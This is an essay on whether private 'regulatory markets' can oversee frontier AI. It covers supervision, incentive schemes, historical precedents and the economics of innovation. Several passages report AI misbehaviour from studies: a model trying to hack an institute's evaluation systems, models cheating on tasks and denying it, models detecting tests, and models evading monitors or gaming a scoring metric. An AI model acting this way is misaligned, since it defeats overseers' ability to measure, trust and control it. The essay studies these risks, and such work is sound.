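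These figures make the supervisor's task look easier than it is because they treat every year alike. Developers replace their models every few months, so a clean record since late 2023 would partly reflect models of GPT-4's generation and would be weak evidence about the models of 2026, which can do far more.

An authority could count smaller incidents instead, as road agencies do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one from its own work. Its testers had misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model they were testing wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

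Incidents like this are useful warnings, but nobody knows how many of them to expect for each catastrophe. A developer that reports few may be safer than its rivals, or it may be looking for them less carefully. If the authority also punished private regulators for their clients' incidents, both regulators and developers would have a reason not to report them.

### Finding a weakness and failing to find one

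An authority that can't judge private regulators by counting catastrophes has to judge their tests, and checking a test is only sometimes easier than designing one. A red team that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin can hand over its prompts, and an official with modest training can run them again. If the red team finds nothing, the official has to decide whether the model is safe or the team didn't look hard enough. That requires knowing which attacks a better team would have tried, how much time and computing those attacks would have needed, and whether the testers set the model up to perform at its best.

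A developer that hopes to release its model wants a report of no serious danger. The supervisor would therefore spend much of its time on negative findings, the kind it can't check simply by rerunning a test.

Hadfield and Clark expect competing regulators to help by exposing each other's cheating. This is reasonable, because a judge who knows no chemistry can follow an argument between two chemists more easily than assess one chemist's report alone. But a private regulator would not normally see a rival's confidential work, and it might hesitate to embarrass a developer it hoped to have as a client. The authority could address these problems by choosing a second regulator itself and ordering it to retest a sample of models. It would still need someone able to settle disagreements between the two regulators.

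### Tests that models recognise

Findings from 2026 suggest that test results are becoming weaker evidence. In May, AISI published a study based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work on current models but rely on features that may not last. One is the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, which testers read to find out what the model is trying to do. The study identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about how much testers can learn from "honeypots", staged situations designed to elicit misbehavior.

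By December, the institute had tested models before release and found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions.

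Models can also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November, recorded more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect, and that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. An outside regulator could do much of this only with access to the company's own systems.

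Cheating is another problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while recognising a test can make it look safer than it is. A supervisor can't correct for both by adjusting every score by the same amount. It has to know how the private regulator built the test and what the model did during it. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Until such tools exist, a supervisor who accepts a pass rate at face value will sometimes approve a test that the model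 recognised.

These problems affect public testers as much as private ones, so they are no reason to prefer direct regulation, but they weaken the reply that checking is easy. An official can learn to read the results of a well-understood test. AI tests are not yet well understood, so for now the official needs nearly as much expertise as the people who designed them.

### Three supervisors who fell behind

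Governments have delegated oversight to private bodies before, and some failures led to official inquiries into the supervisor as well as the company.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its certification work to a unit inside Boeing. Clark and Hadfield explain that under an older arrangement, the manufacturer paid the engineers who did this work, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the new one, Boeing chose and managed them.

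The Transportation Department's inspector general warned about the FAA's oversight of certification years before the crashes. In 2012 the inspector general substantiated complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing accountable, including staff who wanted to remove an administrator of Boeing's certification unit. A 2015 report found that in the previous year the FAA had overseen only 4 percent of the people who did certification work on its behalf. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people and had reviewed the work of nine of them. The FAA's model for allocating inspectors left out the office that oversaw Boeing, and inspectors concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most important to safety.

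At the time of the crashes, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA specialists did not know. Because the aircraft was new, they had no crash record to judge it by and needed to understand the design.

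Clark and Hadfield point out that Boeing was certifying itself, and that an independent safety company would not have had the same conflict of interest. Independence would probably have helped, but an inspector who reviewed the work of nine people out of nearly 400 would have been no more likely to notice a careless independent company.

Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are closer to a regulatory market, because they were independent firms whose judgements had legal force. Investors originally paid for the ratings. From the 1930s American regulators used them to restrict what banks could buy, and in 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started using the ratings of a few approved agencies to set how much capital brokers had to hold. During the 1970s the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer needed a good rating to sell to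 many regulated investors, so the agencies were in effect charging for permission to sell to them.

Many ratings then proved far too high. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 subprime mortgage securities before it developed a model specific to their risks in late 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating that year. The commission blamed lenders, banks and public regulators as well as the rating agencies.

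Better staff at the SEC would not have been enough, because the 2006 Act that gave it more power over credit rating agencies also barred it from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. Hadfield and Clark would also leave methods to private bodies, but they would have government judge the results. The SEC set no required result. It could have counted defaults, but the United States had not had a nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s, so mortgage securities seemed safe until a great many failed together. The 15 clean developer-years present the same problem.

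Competition did not make up for the missing supervision. Standard & Poor's recovered from a series of embarrassing errors by rating more optimistically than its competitors. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to create an Office of Credit Ratings and to staff it with people who understood corporate, municipal and structured debt. Clark and Hadfield note that the office cannot bring enforcement cases itself, and that its annual report does not name the agencies that break the rules. Investors and regulators also rely so heavily on the large agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw those agencies' approved status is hard to believe.

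The American cargo ship El Faro sank in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, and all 33 people aboard died. Investigators mainly blamed the captain's failure to avoid the storm, but they also examined the ship's inspections. The US Coast Guard had delegated most of these to ABS, a classification society. After the sinking, inspectors found serious corrosion in El Faro's sister ship that earlier surveys had missed.

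The Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation reported in 2017 that the Coast Guard had not adequately supervised the work it delegated. The board recommended a national centre of highly trained inspectors, investigators and auditors to oversee every private organisation that did the Coast Guard's work. Delegation may have been part of the problem, since inspectors who rarely examine cargo ships get little practice at judging them. An AI safety institute that stopped testing models and only read private regulators' reports could lose its skills in the same way, and probably faster, because models change so quickly.

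### Paying private regulators to look hard

A supervisor also needs a way to make careful regulation profitable. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this in *Both Eyes Open* using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Their model has 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the payments.

Each private regulator chooses between high and low quality. In the main example, high quality costs the regulator one unit of profit and gives it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator avoids this cost but catches no one. The AI companies race each other to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster, and if caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to work safely, so they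 may always do so, never do so, or do so only under a high-quality regulator.

The government cannot see a regulator's quality directly, so Bova and colleagues compare payments that depend on what it can find out. A flat payment goes to every regulator. A "bounty" goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", every regulator is paid, but the government takes the payment back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns with a payment of 1.2 units when companies work safely only under a high-quality regulator.

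| Payment scheme | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1, because its clients are safe and there is nobody to catch | 0 |
| Vigilant incentives | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because the government takes the payment back |

The bounty fails because a good regulator deters the conduct that would earn it money. In the simulations, regulators stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulatory market. Bova and colleagues add that bounties could tempt regulators to exaggerate dangers, and that a reputation system could do the same if it rewarded regulators mainly for reporting violations.

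Vigilant incentives do better. Many regulators choose to be high-quality where society would want companies to be safe, but some do not. If companies have become safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment and earns 1.2, while a high-quality one earns 0.2. Regulators then become complacent, and unsafe companies return.

Bova and colleagues also compare their regulatory market with a government that regulates directly. They prefer the regulatory market because the government, although it deters more unsafe behaviour, also slows more companies whose risks would have been worth taking. They assume that the government would be just as good at catching unsafe companies, so the comparison cannot settle whether private regulators have more expertise. The model's results also suggest that overregulation is no longer an important concern when harm to outsiders reaches about 20 percent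 of the benefit of getting AI early. For frontier AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, the regulatory market would then lose most of its advantage in the model.

Bova and colleagues say that vigilant incentives also need officials who know about the most advanced AI deployments and can monitor AI companies independently. In the model, the government always discovers an unsafe company that the regulator missed. If it discovers only a share q of them, a low-quality regulator can expect to earn g(1 − q) from a payment of g, while a high-quality one earns g − 1. High quality is then the better choice only if g is greater than 1/q.

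If the government discovers every miss, any payment above one unit, the extra cost of doing the job well, is enough, which matches the original result. If it discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times that cost. The government could get a similar effect for less money by adding a fine to the lost payment, but a private regulator cannot pay more than it owns.

To find dangers that the private regulator missed, the government has to redo the regulator's work on a sample of the models. This takes the same skills as direct regulation, though fewer people.

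The model leaves out some difficulties. In a regulatory market, the developer would pay the regulator, and Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to regulators they consider likely to judge them favourably. They also do not model collusion between developers and regulators, though they warn that a captured regulator might be worse than none if it reassured officials who would otherwise have acted.

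### What California's agency can see

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to judge the methods and technical expertise of independent verification organisations (IVOs). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the requirements will ensure that IVOs use "credible methodologies", but the agency has to decide which methodologies are credible. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected in August 2026 that the bill set "few objective minimum qualifications" for IVOs. BSA opposed building the system before anyone had shown a need for it, but its complaint about qualifications is fair.

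The law does not let an IVO's fee depend on the result, so the fee is close to the flat payment in the model. An IVO can therefore earn the same fee for careful and careless work, and the agency could end the IVO's designation only after learning that the work was poor.

The agency has few ways to find out that an IVO has missed a danger. The text of SB 813 that GovBuddy reproduces does not give the agency a right to test AI models. IVOs may remove details from their annual reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they have to describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The agency would probably hear of most missed dangers only after a public incident or from another tester, such as the federal centre or AISI, so q in the model would be small.

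The agency can borrow expertise from universities, federal agencies and its working groups. The AI company engineers in those groups would be advising on how their own employers are assessed, though rivals might check each other. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and an agency that relied mainly on the industry's advice would run this risk.

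Published best practices would help more, because an agency without its own laboratory could compare an IVO's methods with them. That is much easier than judging the methods from scratch. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's plan to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. But AISI also says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, so a comparison with published practices would miss the newest dangers.

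The FRONTIER Act is closer to vigilant incentives, because an IVO could lose its licence for missing a danger. How well this worked would depend on whether federal testers found such dangers before they caused a catastrophe.

### What the scheme saves

A regulatory market reduces the authority's supervisory work most when each private regulator has many clients. If ten regulators covered 1,000 companies, the authority would supervise ten bodies instead of 1,000, but if three regulators covered five frontier developers, it would supervise three instead of five.

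Private regulators would still save the government some work at the frontier. They would build the test environments, run thousands of automated attacks and read the transcripts, and the supervising authority could repeat a sample of that work. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and the authority might manage with about 25, though that number is a guess. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per specialist, 25 would cost less than $9 million a year, which even the American testing centre's small budget for 2026 would cover.

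However, these 25 would have to be among the best in the field. They would judge new methods, build test models with hidden weaknesses, and decide whether a red team that found nothing had searched properly. A junior tester can run a known attack, but very few people can tell which attacks a red team has missed. Private regulators would want to hire the same people and could pay them more, so the scheme might make these government jobs harder to fill. But over time it might also train more testers, some of whom would later work for government.

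Several governments could share one group of supervisors. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already do something similar for medical device makers. Clark and Hadfield describe how a manufacturer hires one authorised auditor, whose report all five countries accept, and officials supervise the auditors partly by watching them work. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing organisations, some on probation, and 2,711 manufacturers had joined. Its auditors check companies against written quality management standards, which is much easier than judging a search for unknown dangers. Still, if five countries shared a supervisor for frontier AI, they would need one group of experts instead of five.

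Clark and Hadfield warn that each government may leave the others to pay for oversight. Small countries could do this without much harm if at least one large government tested the private regulators' work for itself. If none did, every country would rely on licences that nobody had properly checked.

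## Whether competing private regulators would invent better oversight technology

The expense of supervising private regulators would be easier to accept if competition between them produced better ways of overseeing AI. Hadfield and Clark think it would, and they call this a key reason for creating the market. They think the tools that AI oversight needs are "unlikely to be built in the public sector".

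Supporters argue that requiring every developer to hire a private regulator would make selling oversight a dependable business. Investors would put money into it, and engineers would leave the AI companies to found regulators or work for them. Because clients could move to a rival, each regulator would have to keep spending on better tools. When Clark and Hadfield first made this case, they noted that research on how to regulate took place mostly in government.

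Hadfield and Clark also expect entrepreneurs to notice problems that officials overlook. For example, a medical device that keeps learning after approval does not fit rules written for a fixed product, and people who work on such devices will probably see this first. They might devise a test for software that updates itself, or find a way to show a device is safe using simulated data instead of human trials. Device makers and officials may both prefer to "avert their eyes" from such problems, but entrepreneurs have a reason to examine them because they can sell solutions.

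Competing private regulators could plausibly invent better oversight technology, but simulated data gives a reason for doubt. A device maker would pay for it because trials are slow and expensive. The maker has less reason to ask whether the simulation protects patients as well as a trial would. The argument therefore needs evidence both that a legal duty brings money into oversight technology and that the money goes into finding more dangers.

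### Does a legal duty bring in money?

Pollution control gives good evidence that regulation stimulates invention. A patent study that Hounshell of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote found that in Japan, Germany and the United States, inventions for removing nitrogen oxides from power station smoke came only after the government had imposed strict limits. Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, studied the same technology and found that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones, although American inventors built on earlier foreign patents. If AI oversight works the same way, a country that created a regulatory market would mostly stimulate its own inventors, and those in other countries could later learn from their work.

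Hadfield and Clark use finance as their precedent. After the 2008 crisis, governments required banks to report far more about their risks and trades, and private firms sold them software to do it. Some officials hoped for much more. In 2014 the Bank of England's chief economist described a dream of regulators watching global money flows on a bank of monitors, almost in real time.

*RegTech* (Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when the US Securities and Exchange Commission tightened its internal-control rules for "carrying" broker-dealers, which hold their clients' money or securities. Other broker-dealers faced lighter rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups. McCombs School of Business' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too* summarises the results for 3,317 firms over the three years before and after the change. Carrying firms became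 16 percent more likely to invest in compliance software, and their technology-based compliance jobs grew by 10 percent.

Customer complaints, costly incidents and complaints about employee misconduct each fell by about 4 percent, while spending on information technology rose by 24 percent, according to the McCombs School of Business. Part of the benefit was a side effect, since firms could also use their better compliance data in software for managing customer relationships. The journal version, *Regtech*, describes the savings as modest and reports that profits fell, especially at small firms, and that the industry became more concentrated.

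The duty clearly created a market for tools. But the researchers did not examine whether the rule protected customers' assets, which was its main purpose, so their study does not show whether the tools helped do so. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that vendors in finance have mostly automated rules written by others. A private AI regulator would have to work out the technical requirements too, and that service is much harder to sell.

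### What a fixed threshold pays for

Suppose the government licenses any private regulator that finds at least 95 of every 100 dangerous flaws in a test. Regulators A and B both reach 95 and charge a developer $5 million a year. Each has $1 million to spend on winning the developer's business. A spends it on better tests and finds 99 flaws. B keeps the same tests and cuts its fee to $4 million.

Regulators A and B are both still licensed, so the developer can lawfully release its model after an assessment by either. The developer hires B, saving $1 million and getting fewer awkward findings. B misses five flaws in every hundred and A misses one, so five times as many undetected flaws reach the public.

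A's extra work may have been well worth the money. If each undetected flaw would cause $500,000 of harm on average, spending $1 million to find four more flaws prevents $2 million of harm. The developer will pay for this only if it expects to bear more than half of that harm itself, through lawsuits, repairs or lost customers. It is unlikely to expect that if the flaws help strangers attack other people's computer networks.

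Hadfield and Clark partly intend for regulators to compete on cost, because they rely on the licence to secure the public goals. But they also expect competition to make regulators develop methods that are both "more effective and less costly". A fixed threshold rewards only lower costs, so regulators would focus on those, just as sellers in the market for company law improve what their buyers pay for.

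Cheaper oversight is still useful. Google DeepMind has built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag dangerous requests. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of research, reports that the probes did at least as well as a separate language model given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes and passing 8 percent of the traffic on to the separate model produced fewer errors than using that model for everything. A regulator with tools like these could check every request instead of a sample. Falling costs would improve protection if the licence specified how much traffic to check. If it specified only a pass mark for a single test, the developer would keep most of the saving.

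### Popp's scrubbers

The American attempt to cut sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations is close to a natural experiment on this point. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required most new stations to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the gas from their smoke. A 1990 law repealed that requirement and set up a market in permits. From 1995 the dirtiest stations needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could sell any they did not use, so removing more than 90 percent earned money.

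Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, asked what inventors did under each system. He collected US patents on sulphur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997, along with data on 180 scrubbers that started work between 1973 and 1997. For each year he added up the knowledge in earlier patents, giving a patent granted s years before a weight of

e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))).

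A patent counts for less as the invention goes out of date and for more as engineers take it up, so it counts most four years after its grant. Popp then tested whether scrubbers built when there was more knowledge removed more sulphur dioxide, allowing for the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules that each power station faced. He counted patents from 1990 onwards separately to see whether they had a different effect.

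| | Before the 1990 Act | After the 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one patent on the share of gas removed, after four years | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Effect of a year's patents on the share of gas removed | 0.02 to 0.03 points | 1.58 points |
| Saving per scrubber from one patent, in yearly running costs | $4,077 | $6,445 |

Under the 90 percent rule of 1977, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at cleaning smoke. Of the scrubbers that power stations installed under the rule, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide and only 17 percent removed more. In the 1990s, 73 percent of new scrubbers removed at least 95 percent.

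Popp estimates that one of the earlier patents saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, well above the roughly $1.5 million that American organisations spent on research for each patent. But the savings went to power companies or scrubber makers, and people living downwind gained little.

The number of patents fell after 1990. The permit market changed what inventors worked on without increasing how much they invented. Judging a regulatory market by the capital it attracts or the number of start-ups it produces may therefore be misleading, since a busy industry could be working almost entirely on cheaper compliance.

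The evidence is limited, with only 26 of the 180 scrubbers dating from the 1990s. Low-sulphur coal had also become cheaper, so many stations could meet the new rules by changing fuel, and those that still bought scrubbers may have had special reasons to want good ones. Popp's adjustments deal with some of this but probably not all. Unlike private regulators, scrubber makers sold equipment and did not judge their customers. The incentive is similar, though, because in both cases the buyer has to meet a fixed number and gets nothing for beating it.

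Unfortunately, tradable permits do not carry over to AI, because issuing them would require a precise measure of risks such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, and nobody has one. Permits suit sulphur dioxide because a ton is the same wherever it comes from, and a meter in the chimney can count it.

### Raising the threshold to the best result

A government could instead raise its threshold whenever somebody demonstrates a better result. If regulator A found 99 flaws out of 100, the licence would start to require 99, and regulator B would have to improve or leave the market.

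This can make the invention profitable. Suppose A spends $1 million once to develop the better test, and earns a profit of $500,000 a year on each client. If B loses its licence for a year while it catches up, and its three clients move to A, A earns an extra $1.5 million. But suspending B would leave its clients without a choice of regulator. If the government gives B a year's grace instead, B's clients have no reason to move, and A never recovers its $1 million. A shorter grace period with a higher fee for the inventor might work, but someone would have to set the length of the period and the size of the fee.

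American air pollution rules tried something similar. From 1987, companies applying for certain permits had to consider the strictest available pollution control first, and could reject it only by showing that it was technically or economically infeasible. Popp did not separately test the rule's effect on invention, but the average new scrubber improved little before 1990. He also mentions the "ratchet effect", in which companies may prefer not to find a better method if it only brings a stricter rule. This strongly deters a power company that would have to meet the stricter rule itself. A private regulator is in a different position, because a stricter rule can hurt its rivals more than it hurts the regulator. But its clients would face more findings and perhaps higher fees, and they might avoid a regulator known for raising the standard.

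Hadfield and Clark's plan for red teams sets a moving standard because it refers to "state-of-the-art" attacks. When one team invents a better attack, the expert group can expect the others to keep up. This is considerably better than a fixed pass mark, but it requires the expert group to know each team's best methods, decide when a new one has been shown to work, and tell the other teams enough to hold them to the new standard. The more it tells them, the sooner they can catch up with the inventor.

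Measuring the improvement also takes work. With 100 planted flaws, luck alone would typically shift the gap between A and B by more than two percentage points, so a result of 99% against 95% would not quite prove that A was better. The same percentages would be convincing with 500 flaws. The authority would need new flaws for each round, because regulators would learn the old ones.

Private regulators may have no measurable target to compete on at first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that lawmakers set such targets only later, when they have more data about harm, such as a count of incidents in which models cause injury or damage. Until then, developers could compare private regulators mainly on price and convenience.

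Formal theory also doesn't show that competition by itself would raise quality. In the model by Bova and colleagues, good work depends on the right government payments. The model also has only two quality levels, both fixed in advance, so it can't show whether rivals would keep inventing.

### Methods that are worth more when shared

Tests for AI are hard to sell. A new way of breaking a chatbot's safeguards may be a few paragraphs of text or a short program, which a competitor who sees it can use for almost nothing. Such a method is also more useful when everyone has it, because developers can compare models on the same test and other researchers can find mistakes in it. A private regulator that invents one pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others.

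Publication can also make a test less useful. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports research in which models learned from text describing how evaluations or monitors worked. They then scored as safer on benchmarks and evaded the monitors. A patent would stop rivals from copying a method, but it would also publish a description of how the method works.

Private regulators therefore have good reasons to keep their tests secret, which would harm the public. If three regulators each spend $2 million building much the same test, they spend $6 million on something one of them could have built for a third of that. Outside researchers cannot check whether a secret test measures what its owner claims. A developer that changes regulators cannot compare its new results with its old ones. The most serious problem is that a danger A's test uncovers in one company's model may also exist in the models of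 B's clients, who would not be told about it.

A licence could prevent the worst of this by requiring regulators to report serious weaknesses to the authority and deposit their tests with it in confidence. The authority would then warn other developers about the weaknesses. Regulators could publish the general method and keep the questions private. These rules would be sensible, but each would make an invention a little less profitable, and the case for a market depends on profit to encourage invention.

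Some oversight tools have no good private owner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from audit organisations, universities and companies, divides audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current audits, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. The upper two levels are not yet technically possible.

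The main difficulty is making sure the auditor has seen everything. A developer could switch off a safety feature after the auditor leaves, or train another model without disclosing it. Brundage and colleagues want research on ways for a company to prove what it used its computers for without revealing its secrets, and on devices that signal when a system has changed. Researchers have tried confidential testing on small language models, but the methods are too inefficient for the largest ones.

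Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to pay for this research. They do not ask auditors, which is understandable because an auditor who spent years on such a tool would need every developer to install it, and rival auditors would then benefit too.

### Who has invented the methods so far

Developers have built many of the most important AI oversight methods, though nobody required them to sell oversight. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, which Hadfield and Clark count as a regulatory technology. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, which automatically audits a model's behaviour in many scenarios, and Bloom, an open-source tool for the same kind of work. A recent version of Petri adds 70 scenarios and makes the tests more realistic, so that models are less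 likely to recognise that they are being tested.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as effectively as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses.) Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards.

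Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is the clearest recent case. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how models work and now favours research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more reasoning without writing it out, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its predecessors. Anthropic has therefore built tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it now runs monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

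Outsiders have made important contributions too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed how to generate seemingly meaningless strings of characters that make a chatbot bypass its safeguards. METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, Apollo Research designs tests for deception, and the British government built Inspect, a software framework for evaluating AI models.

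Commercial evaluators are less prominent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* cites a Canadian example as a sign that regulatory markets are gaining ground. Armilla AI, a private evaluator, tested a customer service tool for the telephone company TELUS in English and French, for performance, robustness, bias and fairness. TELUS had a commercial reason to pay because it wanted to know whether its product worked.

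This history is evidence that oversight technology can develop without a regulatory market. It is much weaker evidence that a market would add nothing, because no law has yet created steady demand for private regulators of frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark's complaint that developers set their own tests still applies, and a company can use an excellent monitor without disclosing what it found. An independent regulator would have more reason to build tests that developers don't want.

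An independent regulator would start at a disadvantage because probes and interpretability tools need access to a model's internal activity, which developers seldom give outsiders. If models' outputs keep becoming less informative, a regulator that can see only outputs will fall further behind, however hard it competes. A legal right of access to model internals might do more for private invention than adding another competitor.

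### AI that builds the tools

AI is starting to do some of this research. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated trial, to design new probes. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, it closed about half of the gap between a basic design and the best that DeepMind's researchers had made by hand. It also hit diminishing returns and sometimes exploited the scoring measure without improving the probes. Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses is another example.

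AI agents could weaken one of the main arguments for private regulators, that government can't hire enough engineers. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each government specialist, a tool that takes ten specialists a year to build costs $3.5 million in salaries. If AI agents allow two people to build it in the same time, salaries fall to $700,000, though the agency must also pay for computing. Private regulators would save too, but needing fewer engineers matters more to an agency that struggles to recruit than to a regulator that can offer higher salaries.

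Even with AI research agents, someone still has to decide what to test for, recognise when a tool has learned to exploit its own score, and obtain access to the model. The best research agents also come from the companies being regulated, which have them before anyone else. A regulator that used a developer's model to build tests for that developer's next model would have to consider whether the first model had left gaps in the tests. The same applies to a public institute.

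### Where competition would help

Competition between private regulators would probably make established tests cheaper, quicker and easier for developers to fit into their work. It should also improve tests for faults that cost developers money, such as leaks of customer data or agents that make expensive mistakes. For AI in hiring, banking or cars, a government that can count results could keep raising its threshold, which would push regulators to compete on better protection as well.

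The interests of the AI companies that buy oversight differ most from the public's on the gravest dangers of frontier models, where improvements in oversight are also hardest to measure. Private regulators would still have some reasons to invent, including professional pride, fear of missing something terrible and the wish to impress the licensing body. But these motives don't depend on competition for clients, and they also exist in nonprofits and government institutes.

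Shared tests and the basic research behind them would need separate funding whether the regulators were public or private. A government could charge developers a levy and let universities, public institutes and private regulators apply for the money. Investors in the market Hadfield and Clark propose could still back several rival methods, while the levy would pay for methods that no investor could expect to profit from.

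## Whether a few frontier developers can sustain a market of regulators

Competition can improve oversight only if there are enough developers for private regulators to compete over. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers of a particular type of AI could hardly sustain such a market, because each regulator must have several clients and face a real risk of losing some. They add that competition can fail even in a larger market if one regulator wins too many clients, if developers find it too expensive to switch regulators, or if the regulators collude.

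### How many companies the laws cover

The number of buyers depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. The estimates below are based on what companies have disclosed about their revenue, spending and models, and any estimate could be off by several companies.

| Threshold | Purpose | Companies above it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), "very large": revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Must hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) and an auditor | 6 or 7 |
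| Illinois SB 315: large models and revenue above $500 million | Must hire an auditor every year | 8 to 12 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large": revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Must hire an auditor every year | 10 to 20 |
| EU AI Act: a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties to manage risk, but no duty to hire a private regulator | 12 or more |

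Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic probably meet the highest threshold, and xAI does if its parent company's revenue counts. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold, but many came from the same few companies, so there are fewer buyers than models.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That would include several Chinese developers, some of which spend far less than their American rivals. The definition also keeps up with the technology, whereas a threshold fixed in dollars or computing power covers more companies as the industry grows, including some whose models have fallen well behind.

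H.R. 9925 would give auditors two or three times as many potential clients as it would give IVOs. IVOs, whose work is more difficult and contentious, would therefore have the thinnest market. Lawmakers could enlarge it by lowering the threshold, but most of the added companies would have weaker models and less money.

### What three regulators would cost

As an illustration, suppose three private regulators each need $30 million a year for staff, computing and research, a little more than the $26 million IFP estimated for a limited government testing centre. Together they would need $90 million a year, or $18 million per developer with five developers and $1.8 million with fifty.

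The largest developers could afford either. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.4 percent of it on an $18 million fee. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend more than a third, so a lower threshold works only if it brings in enough companies to cut the fee.

If five developers choose among three regulators and every regulator has a client, at least one regulator has only one. Suppose the split is two, two and one, and each regulator charges its clients a total of $30 million, shared equally. Four developers pay $15 million each, and the fifth pays $30 million. The fifth can cut its bill to $10 million by becoming another regulator's third client, and its old regulator then closes. The two developers still paying $15 million now have a similar reason to move. If nobody intervenes, one regulator ends up with all five clients, each paying $6 million.

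If three regulators split fifty clients 17, 17 and 16, each client pays about $1.76 million at the two larger regulators and $1.88 million at the smallest. A client that left the smallest would become the eighteenth at another and save about $208,000. That is probably too little to justify switching, so three regulators could survive.

The example exaggerates the pressure because some costs rise with every client. If each regulator spent $10 million on shared tools and another $10 million per client, the lone client would pay $20 million and the others $15 million each. The lone client would still have a reason to move, but a weaker one.

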